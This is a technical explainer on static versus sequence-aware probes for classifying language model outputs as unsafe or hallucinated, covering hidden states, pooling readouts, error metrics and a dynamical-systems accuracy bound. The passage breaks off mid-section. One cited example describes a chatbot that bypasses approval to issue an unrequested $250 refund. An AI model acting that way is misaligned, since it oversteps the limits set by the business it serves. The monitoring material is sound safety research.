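# Static Representations and Sequence-Aware Probes for Classifying the Outputs of Language Models

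## What a classifier of model outputs reads

An output classifier is a program that labels text written by a language model, for instance as safe or unsafe, or as accurate or made up. Companies that offer language models to the public run these classifiers alongside the model and block or flag answers that score badly. Many of these classifiers take vectors as input, with one vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers, for each small piece of the text. For an answer of 300 pieces, the classifier has to turn 300 vectors into one score.

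Designers can compress the answer into a single fixed-size vector, called a static representation, for example by averaging its vectors. Or they can build a sequence-aware probe, whose score may change when the same vectors come in a different order. Comparing the two approaches first requires knowing where the vectors come from and what information they already contain.

### From text to hidden states

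Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, compare ways of doing this. Using single characters makes sequences very long (36 tokens for a seven-word sentence), while using whole words requires a huge vocabulary and fails on any word outside it. Current models therefore use word fragments and keep common words whole. If a user asks a chatbot when a singer was born and it answers "She was born in 2002.", the answer might be split into seven tokens: "She", "was", "born", "in", "20", "02" and the full stop.

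The model looks up a learned vector for each token. In the design that Phuong and Hutter write out, it adds a second vector for the position, so that the token $x[t]$ at place $t$ starts as

$$e_t = W_e[:,x[t]] + W_p[:,t],$$

where $W_e$ holds one column per vocabulary item and $W_p$ one column per position. These starting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention takes a weighted average of information from other tokens, with larger weights for the tokens that match the current one better, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately and adds its own result. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the running total as a "residual stream", one per token, from which every component takes its input and to which it adds its output.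 The hidden state of a token at a given layer is this running total at that depth. A model with 32 layers yields 32 hidden states for the token "02", and whoever builds a classifier has to pick a layer or combine several.

Models that write from left to right use causal attention, so the state at position $t$ depends only on positions 1 to $t$. Positions are counted from the start of the user's question, so the state at "02" depends on the question, on "She was born in 20" and on "02" itself, but not on the full stop. A forward pass, which is a single run of the model over the finished text, gives the states at all positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) collects the last layer's states into a matrix with one row per token. Because later tokens cannot change earlier states, a pass over the finished answer gives the same states, apart from rounding, as the model computed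 while writing it.

In principle, a single state is enough to identify the whole prefix. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different inputs almost surely never produce the same state at their last token. Because the model is a smooth (real-analytic) function of its parameters, the parameter settings at which two given inputs produce the same state form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation misses that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not lead into it. But the theorem guarantees only that the states differ, however slightly, so it does not show that a small classifier can extract from the last state what happened forty tokens earlier. The paper's algorithm for recovering the input uses the states at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state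 alone to future work.

Averaging hidden states discards their order, but because of causal context, the average can still reflect the order of the words. If someone swaps two words in the answer, the hidden states change from the first swapped position onwards, which can change the average.

### Whose vectors

The hidden states of the model that wrote the answer are the vectors that take the least extra computation to obtain. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that the model computes these states anyway, so only the classifier adds computation. Their system classifies users' prompts, not outputs. Using the hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

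The states can instead come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. In forced decoding, researchers feed this second model the prompt and the finished answer and record its states as though it were writing that answer. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, feeding answers from one Llama 2 model to a smaller and a larger model in the same family. The recorded states describe how the second model processes the text, and they contain information about how the first model wrote it only to the extent that the text itself does.

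A separate embedding model, a network that turns text into vectors for search and comparison, also requires only the text. In *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, Akrout and Wilson (2026) embed every token of a single response this way and treat the vectors as a path through space. In a companion study, *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026) embed the prompt as well. They write each vector as a function of its own token, $y_k = G(q_k)$. Taken literally, this would mean that the vectors carry no context, and that two answers with the same words in a different order would have the same average. But an embedding model that processes the whole passage puts context into each vector. Whether averaging destroys word order therefore depends on the source of the vectors,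 and applying results from one source to another requires further evidence.

### What the label belongs to

An output is unsafe when it breaks a content policy, and policies differ. One dataset that Akrout and colleagues use has 12 categories of harm, and another has 14.

"Hallucination" has at least two meanings in this literature. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use it for plausible-sounding content that is factually wrong, and they check it against the web. CH-Wang and colleagues use it for content that the source text in the prompt does not support, whether true or false. In their example, the source describes a man who can now buy his wife, Iran, a Nubian goat. The summary "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" contradicts the source. A summary that correctly calls the Nubian goat a British breed is also a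 hallucination under this definition, because the source does not include that fact, but not under the definition of Obeso and colleagues, because it is true.

Labels also differ in what they apply to. Akrout and colleagues give the case of a chatbot that recommends a double dose of adult aspirin and an ice bath for an infant with fever. That answer is dangerous whatever the question was, and one label for the whole output suits it. In "born in 2002", an example from Obeso and colleagues, perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. In a second case from Akrout and colleagues, a customer asks about a package that the tracking system lists as delivered, and the chatbot replies that it has bypassed approval and issued a $250 refund. Both texts look harmless by themselves, and the fault lies in the relation between request and reply. A classifier that receives only the reply's text has little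 evidence of this fault, whereas the hidden states of the generating model also depend on the prompt.

These differences lead to two kinds of training label. A response-level label is one value $y$ for the whole output, while token-level labels are a sequence $y_1, \dots, y_n$. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines token-level detection as giving each token a score between 0 and 1 and flagging the tokens above a threshold. Token labels can be converted into a response label with a logical "or". CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, count a response as hallucinated if any token in it is. A response label can't be converted back into token labels because it doesn't locate the error.

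Both kinds of label are noisy. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, three annotators judged each response and agreed only moderately on whether it contained any hallucination (Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement, was between 0.39 and 0.55). Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search for labelling, and a human checker agreed with it on 84% of 50 sampled spans. With labels this noisy, a gap of a point or two between classifiers may not reflect a real difference.

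### Training a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind is linear. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are the only things to learn, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the label is 1. For states of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3 8B, that makes 4,097 values.

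Logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$ by minimising the log loss, which is $-\log p$ for an example with label 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ for one with label 0, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $(p-y)\,h$, so each training step moves $w$ towards the states of positive examples that scored too low and away from those of negative examples that scored too high. For a toy state $h=(2,-1)$ with label 1, weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $b=0$, the probe gives $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$. One step with learning rate 0.1 changes the weights to about $(0.58,\,0.46)$ and $b$ to about 0.04, which raises the score to 0.67. Training repeats this over thousands of examples until the loss stops falling.

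With token-level labels, every token is a training example and the recipe applies unchanged. A response-level label gives one $y$ for $n$ states, so the designer must first decide how to combine the states or their scores.

### Counting errors

A probe produces scores, and a threshold turns them into decisions. Here are ten invented outputs, four of them unsafe, in order of score.

| Output | Score | True label | Flagged at 0.50 | Flagged at 0.65 |
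|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | unsafe | yes | yes |
| B | 0.80 | unsafe | yes | yes |
| C | 0.70 | safe | yes | yes |
| D | 0.60 | unsafe | yes | no |
| E | 0.40 | safe | no | no |
| F | 0.35 | unsafe | no | no |
| G | 0.30 | safe | no | no |
| H | 0.20 | safe | no | no |
| I | 0.10 | safe | no | no |
| J | 0.05 | safe | no | no |

The false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe outputs that it misses. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier flags one of the six safe outputs (C) and misses one of the four unsafe ones (F), so the rates are 17% and 25%. F1 is the harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, of precision ($P$), the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, and recall ($R$), the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier flags. Precision and recall are both 3/4 at this threshold, so F1 is 0.75. At 0.65, precision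 falls to 2/3 and recall to 1/2, so F1 drops to 0.57.

AUROC requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe output scores above a random safe one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of an unsafe and a safe output, and the unsafe output scores higher in 21 of them (D scores below C, and F scores below C and E). This gives an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 50% for chance. Since AUROC depends only on the ranking, a detector can do well on it and still fail in use because the threshold chosen on one dataset is wrong for the next. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports such a case, in which the variant with the best AUROC did much worse on F1 with one of the two models studied.

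F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how common the positive class is. In one of CH-Wang and colleagues' tasks, 70% of the responses contained a hallucination, and random guessing, with the rate of positive guesses tuned, scored an F1 of 0.79. On another task, with 28% positives, the same method scored only 0.43.

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of positives than real traffic does. Suppose one output in 10,000 is unsafe, and a classifier misses 10% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Among a million outputs, 100 are unsafe, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 safe outputs, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct. On a test set where one output in ten is unsafe, 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

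A rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise's *ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls such safety-relevant conversations "extremely rare". These figures concern conversations with distressed users, not unsafe outputs, but they indicate the scale. Developers therefore aim for few false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its input and output classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic, or about 19 conversations. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold for their prompt classifier, they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Developers can also run a probe that needs little compute first and follow it with a classifier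 that needs more, as in the production system of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), so that a false alarm at the first stage does not have to lead to a refusal.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every unsafe output at low false positive rates. For example, if 1% of safe outputs score above all unsafe outputs and the other 99% score below them all, the AUROC is 99%, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 1% catches no unsafe outputs.

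### Many vectors, one decision

In a model of width 4,096, the seven tokens of "She was born in 2002." produce 28,672 numbers at a single layer, and a 500-token answer produces about two million. The readout, the rule that turns these vectors into a score, must discard nearly all of this to reach one yes-or-no decision. Akrout and Wilson argue that a classifier which discards the order of the vectors has a minimum error that better training cannot reduce. In a causal model, however, each hidden state already depends on everything before it, so much of the order may survive in a single vector or an average. How much information can a readout discard, and of what kind, before it can no longer predict the label?

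## Static and sequence-aware readouts

A readout's formula shows what information it discards. Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the hidden states of an $n$-token output at one layer, and let $s_t = w^\top h_t$ be the score that a linear probe gives to token $t$. Each readout below produces one number $f$, which is the value before the sigmoid. The formulas omit the offset $b$ because it only shifts $f$.

### The formulas, from one position to a transition model

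The least demanding readout keeps a single state, usually the last, and scores it: $f = w^\top h_n$. The mean readout scores the average state instead:

$$f = w^\top \bar h, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t.$$

A per-dimension maximum also builds one vector, with entries $v[j] = \max_t h_t[j]$, and then applies $w$ to it. These entries can come from different tokens, so $v$ may not resemble any state that the model produced. The maximum of token scores, $f = \max_t s_t$, applies $w$ to each token's state first and then keeps the highest score.

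These readouts discard different information. Suppose one output has the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), another has (1, 1) and (0, 0), and $w = (1, 1)$. Both outputs have the average (½, ½) and the per-dimension maximum (1, 1). But the highest token score is 1 in the first output and 2 in the second, because both features occur at the same token only in the second.

Attention pooling learns how much each token should count:

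$$f = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\, v^\top h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top h_u)}.$$

The vector $q$ sets the weights and $v$ sets what each token contributes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used this form in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they trained probes to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They also tried a "softmax" probe that uses one vector for both purposes and divides the scores by a temperature before computing the weights. A very high temperature makes all weights equal and gives the mean of the token scores, while a temperature near zero gives their maximum.

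Small changes to the weights affect how much a single token can contribute. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, squash $q^\top h_t$ into the range from −1 to 1 before exponentiating. This limits each token's weight to at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that of any other, so one token in a 500-token text gets at most about 1.5% of the total. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe, designed for harmful passages inside long prompts, replaces the weighted average with a maximum over tokens for each of several value vectors $v_k$ and adds up the results, $f = \sum_k \max_t v_k^\top y_t$, where $y_t$ is the state after a small neural network has transformed it.

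The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in each window of $T$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$f = \max_{i} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{i+T-1} s_t.$$

With $T=1$ this is the maximum of token scores, and with $T=n$ it is the mean. McKenzie and colleagues used $T=40$. Kramár and colleagues combined the idea with attention weights inside windows of 10 tokens.

An exponential moving average has no hard window. It starts from $m_0 = 0$ and updates

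$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}, \qquad f = \max_t m_t.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Kramár and colleagues use, the newest token counts for 50%, the one before it for 25%, and the latest five together for 97%. The weights $w$ come from an ordinary mean probe, and the smoothing happens only when the probe is used.

A recurrent model generalises this update. It keeps a memory vector, $r_t = g(r_{t-1}, h_t)$, where $g$ is a learned network, and scores the final one, $f = w^\top r_n$. A convolutional model computes $c_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} U_k h_{t+k}\big)$ for each window of $K$ tokens (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero) and then pools the $c_t$, often by taking the maximum. Each position in the window has its own matrix $U_k$, so the result can differ between "A, then B" and "B, then A", which a rolling mean can't distinguish because it weights all positions equally.

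A transition model describes how one state leads to the next. For each class the designer fits a matrix that predicts $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$, say $A_1$ for unsafe outputs and $A_0$ for safe ones. The score compares the prediction errors:

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \Big( \lVert h_{t+1} - A_0 h_t \rVert^2 - \lVert h_{t+1} - A_1 h_t \rVert^2 \Big).$$

It is positive when the unsafe matrix predicts the path better.

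### Averaging vectors and averaging scores

For a linear probe, scoring the average vector and averaging the token scores are the same operation:

$$w^\top \bar h = w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t w^\top h_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t.$$

The proof uses only linearity, and the offset is unchanged because the average of $n$ copies of $b$ is $b$. A probe trained only on averaged states therefore also gives a score for every token, without further training. These token scores may be poor, because the training loss depended only on their average, and many different sets of token scores have the same average.

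The identity does not hold when a nonlinear function, such as the sigmoid, is applied to each token before averaging. Two tokens with scores 0 and 4 have an average score of 2, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.88. Applying the sigmoid to each score first gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average to 0.74.

A linear probe gives the same result whether the average is taken before or after applying it, but with a hidden layer the order can affect which outputs the probe can separate. In the earlier example, the output with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the one with states (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same average, (½, ½), so no network that receives only the average can separate them. But a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h[1] + h[2] - 1)$ for each token gives 0 and 0 for the first output and 1 and 0 for the second, so the averages of its results are 0 and ½. Published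 descriptions can be unclear about the order. Kramár and colleagues describe their multilayer probe in words as a network applied to the pooled vector, while their formula averages the network's results over the tokens.

### The permutation test

A readout is order-blind, or permutation-invariant, if reordering the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ without altering them never changes its score, whatever the vectors are. If any reordering of any set of vectors changes the score, the readout can use order.

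The table applies the test to single-number toy states with $w = 1$, so each state equals its score. The three columns hold the same four numbers in different orders. In the fifth row, each position weight is double the previous one. The transition model compares "each state is half the previous one" (unsafe) with "each state is double the previous one" (safe).

| Readout | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 4 |
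|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum of token scores | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention pooling without position weights ($q = v = 1$) | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Attention pooling with position weights only ($q = 0$, $v = 1$) | 0.53 | 0.80 | 2.67 |
| Maximum of rolling means, $T=2$ | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum of exponential moving average, $\alpha=0.5$ | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
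| Transition model, halving against doubling | 51 | 75 | −9 |

The last-position readout is hard to classify as static or sequence-aware. Its representation is static because the classifier receives one fixed-size vector, but the score changes when a reordering puts a different vector last. The readout uses order only to select that vector, so rearranging the other $n-1$ states has no effect.

Attention pooling can be static or sequence-aware, depending on whether the weights use token position. In the version of McKenzie and colleagues, a token's weight depends on its own vector and on a sum over all vectors, so reordering the vectors doesn't change it. EleutherAI, a research group, published attention probes that add a learned multiple of the token's position to $q^\top h_t$ before the exponential. That makes the probe sequence-aware, and if the multiple grows without limit, all the weight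 goes to the last token. People call both versions attention probes, so you can't tell from the name whether a probe is static.

Having more parameters does not by itself make a probe sequence-aware. The largest probe of Meyoyan and Del Corro, with up to 35 million parameters, uses self-attention to combine each token's vector with information from all the others, then pools the results. Its formula contains no position term, so reordering the input vectors reorders the self-attention outputs in the same way, and pooling then removes the order. Like a plain mean, the probe gives the same output whatever the order of the vectors.

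Rolling windows use order, but only locally. Moving the 2 away from the 4 lowers the score from 3 to 2 because the two no longer share a window. Reversing the whole sequence leaves the score unchanged because the same tokens still share windows. The readout therefore depends on whether high scores are close together, not on which came first. The moving average runs in one direction, so reversing the sequence can change it, as it does in the last column.

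Whether a readout is static or sequence-aware depends on what its formula allows. An attention probe whose learned position multiple is close to zero is still sequence-aware, even though it ignores order in practice.

### Static does not mean single-pass

Separately, methods differ in how many times they run the language model. A single-pass method needs one generated output and one run of the model. Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes are single-pass because they produce the label from the same forward pass the model performs for generation, with no further call to any model.

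Sequence-aware probes can run in a single pass as easily as static ones. As the model generates text, a program can keep a running sum for the mean, the last $T$ scores and the highest window mean so far for the rolling means, the current value and the maximum for the moving average, and one memory vector for a recurrent model. Kramár and colleagues point out that attention pooling doesn't require going back over earlier tokens either, even though each new token changes all their weights. The program keeps running totals of $\exp(q^\top h_t)\, v^\top h_t$ and $\exp(q^\top h_t)$, and the score is the first divided by the second.

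A static method can also need many passes. For example, a detector might sample ten answers to the same question, average the states of each, and measure how far apart the ten averages are. This detector uses only static vectors, but it needs ten generated outputs.

### Shuffling the text and shuffling the states

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to repair a lamp. It could answer "Cut the power. Touch the wire." or "Touch the wire. Cut the power." The second answer could kill the person, but both contain the same words equally often, so a classifier that receives only word counts must give them the same score. If the two answers are equally common, the classifier will get half of them wrong.

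Averaging one fixed vector per word has the same defect. Adding a position vector to each word vector, as in the input layer that Phuong and Hutter write out, doesn't fix it, because positions 1 to 8 contribute the same total whichever words occupy them. Reordering the words therefore leaves the average unchanged.

Causal attention changes the average. In a simplified example, each instruction is one token, with $C = (1, 0)$ for cutting the power and $T = (0, 1)$ for touching the wire. A token's state is its own vector plus the average of all vectors up to and including its own.

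| Order | First state | Second state | Average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, then touch | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Touch, then cut | (0, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 1.25) |

A linear probe with $w = (-1, 1)$ scores the safe order −0.5 and the dangerous order +0.5. The averages differ because the first instruction contributes to both states, while the second contributes to only one. Real models have many layers and learned weights, and may well produce a more useful direction, such as one that is active at "wire" only when nothing before it has cut the power. Whether a given model does this has to be tested.

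Swapping the two hidden states of the safe answer without changing its text leaves their average at (1.25, 0.75). The mean of causal hidden states is therefore order-blind by the permutation test, yet it separates two texts that differ only in order.

When "shuffling" lowers a probe's accuracy, the meaning of the result depends on what was shuffled. Shuffling the states tests only the readout, while shuffling the words and running the model again tests the model and the readout together. Scrambled text is also unlike the model's training data, so the states may get worse for reasons unrelated to how the readout combines them.

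### What a sum can hold

A readout that ignores order can still be far more powerful than an average. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function of a set ignores the order of its elements exactly when it has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big),$$

provided that the elements come from a countable universe, meaning one whose members can all receive whole numbers as labels. The function $\phi$ transforms each element separately and $\rho$ processes the total. The linear mean probe is a case in which $\phi$ does nothing to the state except append a 1, so that the total also contains the count $n$ to divide by.

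One direction of the proof is immediate, since a sum doesn't depend on order. For the other, we number the possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, let $c(x)$ be the number assigned to $x$, and set $\phi(x) = 4^{-c(x)}$. The set of elements 1 and 3 then has the sum $4^{-1} + 4^{-3} = 0.265625$, which is 0.101 in base 4. Each set has its own pattern of digits, so $\rho$ can map each sum to the right answer for its set.

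The construction assumes that no element occurs twice. Four copies of element 2 sum to $4 \times 1/16 = 1/4$, the same as one copy of element 1. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) removed this restriction for finite collections by assigning each element its own prime $p$ and summing the values $-\log p$. The sum determines the product of the primes, which has only one prime factorisation.

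For real numbers such codes are useless in practice, because they are highly discontinuous and a neural network can only compute continuous functions. Zaheer and colleagues gave a continuous alternative for sets of a fixed size $M$, with $\phi(x) = (1, x, x^2, \dots, x^M)$. Summing $\phi$ over the set gives sums of powers, which determine the coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are the set's elements, so the set can be recovered from them. For 0.2 and 0.6, the sum is 0.8 and the sum of squares is 0.40, so the product is $(0.8^2 - 0.40)/2 = 0.12$. The only roots of the polynomial $x^2 - 0.8x + 0.12$ are 0.2 and 0.6.

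Storing a set of $M$ numbers this way takes $M+1$ numbers. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that $M$ are enough, and that with fewer, some continuous functions, including the maximum, cannot be represented. If one could always compute the largest element from the sum of the $\phi(x)$, one could subtract that element's $\phi$, compute the next largest from what remains, and so on until the whole set was known. The sum would then continuously encode every set of $M$ numbers in fewer than $M$ numbers, with no two sets sharing an encoding, which is topologically impossible. The mean needs far fewer numbers, and a readout that pools by maximum computes the maximum directly.

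The limit also applies to approximation. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, proved that with even one dimension too few, there are functions made of flat pieces on which the best such model has a worst-case error no smaller than that of always answering zero. This result concerns worst cases rather than typical data. In the 2019 experiments, the width that networks needed to predict the median of a set grew roughly in line with the size of the set but stayed below it. The networks could lose some information because they were estimating the median from the kind of data they had seen.

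For vectors such as hidden states, the widths known to suffice are very large. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, proved that for $N$ vectors of $D$ numbers each, a width between $ND$ and $N^4D^2$ is enough to represent every continuous order-blind function. For 500 tokens and $D = 4{,}096$, the lower end is about two million, as many numbers as the states themselves contain, so storing an arbitrary set of states without loss saves no space. The upper end is about $10^{18}$. Wang and colleagues did not study the complexity of $\rho$, but they note that it may also be complicated.

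### What a small readout can learn

For causal hidden states, the theory leads to an odd conclusion. The uniqueness that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for last-token states, and confirmed in billions of comparisons across six models, holds at every position, because each state of an output is the last-token state of the text up to that point. Mix up all the states of one output, and each still identifies its own prefix, whose length gives its original place. Someone with the model and the prompt could even put them back in order, by trying every vocabulary item as the next token and checking whether the resulting state is in the heap. (Exceptions exist. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, for example, the states can't tell them apart.)

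The unordered set of causal states thus almost surely determines the sequence. There are finitely many possible states, since the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, and no state occurs twice in one output. The first Deep Sets proof assumes these conditions. A readout of the form $\rho(\sum_t \phi(h_t))$ can therefore, in principle, compute any label, including one that depends entirely on word order.

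But that $\phi$ would be a lookup table for every prefix the model could process, and nobody can train one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* makes the same distinction for a related task, where the states determine the correct text but computing it is difficult. A linear mean probe with 4,097 parameters and a few thousand labelled outputs can use token order only where the model has already encoded it as a direction in the individual states, as in the second table. Otherwise, the readout has to find the relation between tokens itself.

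That is hard to do with a sum. In the 2021 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues illustrate this with the task of judging how well a set of ingredients goes together. Since $\phi$ processes garlic and vanilla separately, its outputs can't represent that they clash, and $\rho$ has to learn this from the total. Functions that take in two elements at a time make such relations easier to learn, but they require more computation. A probe for the lamp instructions would face the same difficulty if its states carried no context. Comparing pairs would not be enough either, unless the comparison also recorded which instruction came first.

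The ability to use order can also reduce accuracy. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up lists of at most ten digits and tested them on lists of up to 100. A network that ignores order lost much less accuracy on longer lists than two kinds of recurrent network of similar size. The recurrent networks had to learn from examples that a sum doesn't depend on the order of its digits, while the other network had this built into its design. A probe that ignores order may have the same advantage when the label doesn't depend on order, such as whether a text contains a slur.

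Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes range from about 3,000 parameters for plain pooling to 35 million for self-attention, and the larger ones did better on user prompts. None of them can use the order of the states within a layer, so the gain must come from better weighting, from relations between tokens or simply from capacity. To show that a gain comes from order, an experimenter has to compare a sequence-aware probe with an order-blind one of similar size, trained the same way on the same labels, or shuffle the states and check that the advantage disappears.

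## The accuracy floor for classifiers that ignore token dynamics

The main theoretical argument for sequence-aware classifiers is a theorem that Akrout and Wilson published in July 2026. They treat the token vectors of an output as the path of a dynamical system, a rule that produces each state from the one before it, and assume that correct and hallucinated outputs follow different rules. Two such rules can produce each vector equally often but have different transitions between vectors. A classifier that judges a single token using only how often each vector occurs then does no better than guessing, however much data it trains on. A classifier that averages over a whole output can do better, because the distribution of the average also depends on how neighbouring tokens relate.

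### Fitting a rule to token vectors

The rules come from a method that Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, introduced two months earlier. It builds on the Koopman operator. Suppose a system moves by $x_{k+1} = F(x_k)$, and $g$ is some measurement of its state. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns $g$ into the same measurement taken one step later:

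$$[\mathcal{K}g](x) = g(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even when $F$ is not, because the later value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their later values. The drawback is that it acts on every possible measurement, and there are infinitely many.

Sometimes tracking a few extra quantities is enough to make a nonlinear system linear. Suppose $x_1$ halves at each step and $x_2$ becomes $0.8x_2 + x_1^2$. The square makes the rule nonlinear. But if we also track $x_1^2$ as a third number, which falls to a quarter of its value at each step, all three new values are linear combinations of the old ones, so a 3 × 3 matrix describes the system exactly.

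Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates such a matrix from data. In the extended version, one lifts each vector $y_k$ to a longer vector $z_k$ by appending nonlinear functions of its entries, then chooses the matrix $A$ that minimises the sum of $\lVert z_{k+1} - A z_k \rVert^2$ over all observed transitions. Wilson and Akrout reduce each token's embedding to 500 dominant directions and append polynomials of up to fourth order in some of them. As in the transition model of the previous section, they fit one matrix to each class, $A_c$ to correct outputs and $A_h$ to hallucinated ones, and compare the total squared prediction errors, $S_c$ and $S_h$. The score is

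$$\Delta\mathcal{E} = \sqrt{S_h} - \sqrt{S_c}.$$

A score below a threshold $\eta$ counts as hallucinated. With $\eta = 0$, the square roots make no difference to the decision.

It is still unclear how well a single matrix describes text. *ReLaX* (2025) notes that DMD often produces spurious eigenvalues on complex systems and loses important modes. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) found that one matrix predicts a language model's state at the next layer, rather than the next token, to within about 18%. Each layer only adds to a running total, whereas the next token may be an entirely different word. A single matrix also predicts each state from only the one before it. *DMDIntel* (2026), which uses DMD to rank input tokens by importance, includes a version that uses several earlier states.

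### The premises

Akrout and Wilson suppose that the lifted vectors of a correct output follow

$$z_{k+1} = A_c z_k + \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(m_c, \Sigma_c),$$

and that hallucinated outputs follow the same equation with $A_h$, $m_h$ and $\Sigma_h$. Both systems must be stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of the matrix has absolute value below 1, so the influence of early tokens fades. The noise terms must be Gaussian and independent of one another.

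Each system then has one stationary distribution, which stays the same from step to step. It is Gaussian, with mean $\mu = (I - A)^{-1}m$ and a covariance $G$ that solves $G = AGA^\top + \Sigma$, which means that the spread that survives one step plus the new noise equals the previous spread. The theorem compares the two systems' stationary distributions, which are the marginal distributions of a single token's vector, considered apart from the other tokens.

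To test the noise premise, Akrout and Wilson collected 80,000 prediction errors on a hallucination dataset, HaluEval. A normal curve fits the histogram of these errors well in the first three directions, but a histogram doesn't show whether the errors are independent of the current state or of each other. The lifted coordinates also can't satisfy the premise exactly. If one coordinate holds $y^2$, its next value must be the square of the next $y$, and adding separate Gaussian noise to both coordinates would break that relation.

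### The floor in one dimension

The simplest example has one number per token:

$$y_{k+1} = a\,y_k + \text{noise of variance } 1-a^2.$$

Let $a = 0.9$ for correct outputs and $a = -0.9$ for hallucinated ones. Neighbouring values are similar in a correct output, while in a hallucinated one they usually have opposite signs. The stationary variance is $a^2 + (1 - a^2) = 1$ in both cases, so both marginal distributions are $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and a classifier that sees only one token performs at chance.

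In higher dimensions, Akrout and Wilson give the example of scaled rotations, which turn the state by some angle and shrink it. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, the stationary distribution doesn't depend on the angle.

For two equally common classes, the smallest possible error of a classifier that receives one draw is

$$P_{\text{error}} = \tfrac12\big(1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_c, p_h)\big),$$

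where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 in the example, so the error is 50%.

The transitions separate the classes easily. Akrout and Wilson measure this with the dynamical discriminability

$$\delta^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(A_c - A_h)z_k \rVert^2,$$

where $P$ drops the appended coordinates. It is the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. In the example it equals $(0.9 + 0.9)^2 \times 1 = 3.24$. On a correct output, the right model has a residual variance of 0.19, while the wrong one has $0.19 + 3.24 = 3.43$.

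In this case the whole method reduces to one sum:

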